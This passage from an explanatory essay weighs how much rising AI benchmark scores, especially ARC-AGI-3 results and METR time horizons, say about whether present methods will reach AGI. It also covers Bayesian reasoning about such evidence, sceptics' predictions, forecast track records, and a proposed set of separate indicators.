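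Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task. If AI instead had to handle projects of two working years (about 4,000 hours) on its own, the threshold would be 50 times higher. Reaching it would take 5.6 more doublings, or about two more years at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

The last assumption is safest for a proxy that covers everything AGI requires. A mathematics index, for example, would not have shown that GPT-5 completely lacked long-term memory. Obstacles outside the model also matter if AGI means replacing human labour. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median for full automation of labour was 2116. Different wording can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, so wording probably doesn't explain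 the whole 69-year gap.

### When does a rising score count as evidence?

Sarma and colleagues note that people who think present methods will suffice and people who think something is missing both expect benchmark scores to keep rising. Another rise therefore does little to settle the disagreement. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. When both sides expect the evidence, that ratio is close to one and the odds barely change.

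Suppose someone starts with even odds that present methods will suffice. The probabilities below are invented:

| Evidence | Probability if present methods suffice | Probability if something is missing | Belief that present methods suffice, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar index keeps rising | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| The index stalls | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| A model passes a test of the disputed ability | 60% | 10% | 86% |
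| No model passes it | 40% | 90% | 31% |

Another rise in the index multiplies the odds by 95/90, or about 1.06, which barely changes the person's belief. A pass on the disputed test multiplies them by 60/10, or 6. The disputed test is more informative because the probability of a pass differs so much between the two hypotheses, not because the test is harder.

A run of rises in an index is weaker evidence than it seems. Ten independent rises would bring the probability that present methods lead to AGI to 63%, but successive points on an index aren't independent, since much the same methods and tests produce them all. A stall would be more informative than another rise, because neither side expects one and it is twice as likely if present methods are missing something.

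People need to state these probabilities before the test, because after a pass a sceptic can always say that the test never required the missing ability. If the sceptic would have given a pass a 40% chance all along, the pass raises the odds only by a factor of 1.5, and the belief only from 50% to 60%.

### ARC-AGI, a test built for the disagreement

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system reasons about problems it hasn't seen before. He thought ordinary benchmarks mostly tested knowledge, which models can absorb from text. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, a system that has learned thousands of skills but needs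 enormous amounts of practice for each new one is not an AGI.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the puzzles harder. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

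The scores measure efficiency as well as success. On each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs ten times as many actions therefore gets 1%, not 10%. A model that solved every level with 26% more actions than the human would score about 63%. If all levels counted equally, so would one that matched the human on 63% of levels and failed the rest.

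Chollet said in advance what rapid progress would mean. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports his view that any quick improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum:

| Model | Date of result, 2026 | Standard set-up | With the developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.43% | |
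| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's settings also preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that lowering Astra's reasoning effort from maximum to medium cut its score from 62.7% to 38.6% in the standard set-up, but only from 98.6% to 98.4% with OpenAI's settings.

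*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect result to the surrounding software. The standard scores are fairer for comparing developers, but the higher ones are more relevant to whether present methods suffice for AGI, because that software is also a present method. Chollet makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer, but not software built for the test. Gains from such software may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 97.1% on a familiar game with hand-written software and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

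So how much should Astra's score change anyone's mind? It is strong evidence against the claim that present models can't learn an unfamiliar game efficiently. In The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, ARC Prize traced scores below 1% to recurring mistakes in 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Four months later, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. (ARC Prize revised five of its figures for Astra soon after publication, according to Constantin.)

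The score is weaker evidence about AGI as a whole. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's warning that a perfect score is not proof of AGI, because the games are closed and predictable in ways the real world isn't. At Astra's launch, though, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later look back on Astra as the model that reached AGI.

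Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, agrees that success on the test isn't proof. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the model impressive and says the main question is how robust its abilities are. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Marcus sees this as vindication, because he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of this kind.

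Optimists can reply that a neural network learned to build them. Both sides can claim the result because they never agreed on what "present methods" includes. Outsiders also know little about how Astra works, so they can't be sure which methods produced its score.

A high score on the earlier puzzles doesn't require a general system. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The model is smaller than the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The contest's winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The 2026 winner ran without internet access on open-source AI, according to its makers' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

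### Is a new test a moved goalpost?

ARC Prize describes its series of tests as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so it has to retire a test that no longer shows a gap. This is more defensible than promising to call a machine intelligent once it passes a test and then demanding a harder one when it does, because that position can never be proved wrong. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version in December 2024, Chollet wrote that a pass didn't amount to AGI. He said AGI would have arrived when people could no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, a criterion that doesn't depend on any single version of the test.

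This practice makes low scores at launch uninformative. A designer who wants a test that models fail will keep looking until they find one, whether or not present methods are sufficient for AGI. How long the test stays hard for models is more informative. The first version lasted about five years, the second about one, and the third a little over five months. But the versions differ in difficulty, and developers have paid more attention to each new one, so these times are only a rough guide.

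ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, may be harder to justify as a test of AGI. According to Faisal, it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Most people rarely produce those on demand. If ordinary people fail the tasks too, a model's failure won't show that it falls short of ARC Prize's definition of AGI.

### How have the sceptics' predictions held up?

Language models' failures on novel puzzles used to be among the sceptics' best evidence. In March 2025 the best-known models scored at or near zero on ARC-AGI-2. Some sceptics were wrong, or at least went much too far, when they concluded from this that such models couldn't generalise. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that language models could never reach human-level intelligence because they lack world models, sensory input and the ability to plan. Astra's play shows that a system built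 by a language-model developer can model and plan in an unfamiliar game, though it provides little evidence about sensory input.

Claims that AI can't produce anything new have also fared badly, since AI has produced new mathematical results. Sarma and colleagues describe a narrower claim, that current systems can't invent the new architectures AGI would require. Mathematical results don't settle this narrower claim, because a computer can often check them, while testing an architecture may require an expensive training run.

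The lack of **continual learning** remains a serious objection. A person keeps learning on the job, while a model normally stops learning when its training ends. OpenAI's settings carried Astra's reasoning from one move to the next, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't require a model to do better next month because of what it did today. Optimists reply that a model could keep its experience in its working text instead. At 40,000 tokens a day, a month of experience would fill 1.2 million tokens and three years about 44 million. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether models can make good use of such long records.

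Capability trackers do little to test learning from video. Text comes in ready-made units, so a model can assign a probability to each possible next word. Video has no obvious equivalent, and there are far too many possible next frames to list. LeCun proposes systems that predict abstract features of a scene instead of its pixels. Most trackers rely on text and code, so a rising score can't show whether ordinary language models will need a similar approach.

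The evidence from robotics is mixed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 has succeeded on working production lines, which is evidence against claims that the field has barely moved. But a factory line is a controlled environment, and the previous version usually failed to screw in a light bulb.

Reliability is also a problem. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, reliability would be the most likely reason. Three years later, even the best models rarely complete a long office task in full.

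Sceptics' failed predictions mostly concern tasks with quick, clear feedback, where a developer can give a model almost unlimited practice. The predictions that still hold mostly concern physical work, long experience or human judgement. Sceptics deserve less trust after being so wrong about puzzles and mathematics, but models' success on those tasks doesn't automatically carry over to the remaining problems.

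### How good are forecasts drawn from trackers?

Forecasts of a tracker's future readings have sometimes been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest measured horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between roughly 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

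That didn't exceed Cotra's forecast, but it left room for only one more doubling in the next ten months. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Cotra decided the forecast was much too low and guessed the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

The same chart supports very different predictions. If the time horizon was 12 hours in early February and grows at METR's long-run rate, doubling every 196 days, it will reach about 38 hours by the end of the year. At the rate since 2023 it will reach about 68 hours, and at the rate since 2024 about 156. METR's original task suite can't show which prediction is closest, because its estimates became unreliable above 16 hours.

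Alberto made a cruder forecast in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had just scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, about 18 times GPT-5.5's score three months earlier. Alberto remarked, with some irony, that if the trend continued, the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% in September.

Forecasts of AGI itself have a worse record. The dates that readers drew in 2023 from Thompson's countdown have all passed. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older AI predictions in which experts' forecasts resembled both those of non-experts and past predictions that had failed. Nobody can yet show a good record at predicting AGI, because no forecast of its arrival has come true.

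The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, used time horizons to estimate when AI might automate AI research. Sarma and colleagues cite that forecast and METR's data in projecting that, if the faster recent trend held, AI agents could manage week-long projects as early as late 2026 or early 2027. They suggest this might be enough to start a cycle in which AI speeds up its own development. Benjamin Todd roughly estimates that the strongest available models have a time horizon close to a working week, so the projection about week-long projects looks about right.

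Estimates of how horizons translate into automated research have been much less stable. In late 2025 the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In November 2026 the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Every forecaster in it now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Before the update, even the forecaster with the earliest estimate had given only even odds of that before 2029.

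Time horizons rose throughout this period, so the trend alone can't explain why the forecasts moved later and then earlier. The main evidence for the November revision was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. That estimate is more relevant to the forecast than another time-horizon measurement, but outsiders can check much less of it.

### Separate indicators for separate disagreements

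Instead of one number, Sarma and colleagues propose several indicators, each tied to a specific disagreement. Their own readings date from early 2026, when they judged models well below experts on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath. The table keeps their indicators and adds newer evidence:

| Indicator | Disagreement | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of novel reasoning | Can present methods handle problems unlike their training data? | ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 99.9% |
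| Share of AI research done by AI | Will AI speed up its own development? | METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI assistance |
| Productivity and depth of adoption | How quickly will capable AI change the economy? | The best agent matched professionals on 16% of freelance projects |
| Gains from larger training runs | Does more computing power still pay off? | OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly, though the company credits research as well as computing power |
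| Security-related skills | Can models carry out operations, or only describe them? | GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox |

Averaging these rows would hide the contrasts between them, which are their most interesting feature. A middling average could come from rapid gains in reasoning and slow adoption, which would suggest that present methods are working but businesses can't yet use the results. The same average could come from slow gains in reasoning and rapid adoption, which would suggest that businesses can use the results but present methods aren't working well.

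Each indicator still needs careful interpretation. AI might do a growing share of AI research without speeding it up, if researchers need the extra help just to maintain the current pace. The best data on this are inside the laboratories. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against treating such thresholds as automatic triggers, because people rarely agree on what a milestone means when it is reached.

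Their list has no separate row for continual learning or physical skill, two of the areas where sceptics' arguments have held up best. A test of continual learning could give an AI system the same office job for six months, with new assignments each week, and compare its error rates in the first and last months. Optimists about long working texts should expect the error rate to fall as it does for a new employee, while sceptics should expect it to level off once the system's notes become too long to use well. Testers would have to keep the underlying model fixed, because an upgrade partway through could reduce errors without any learning on the job.
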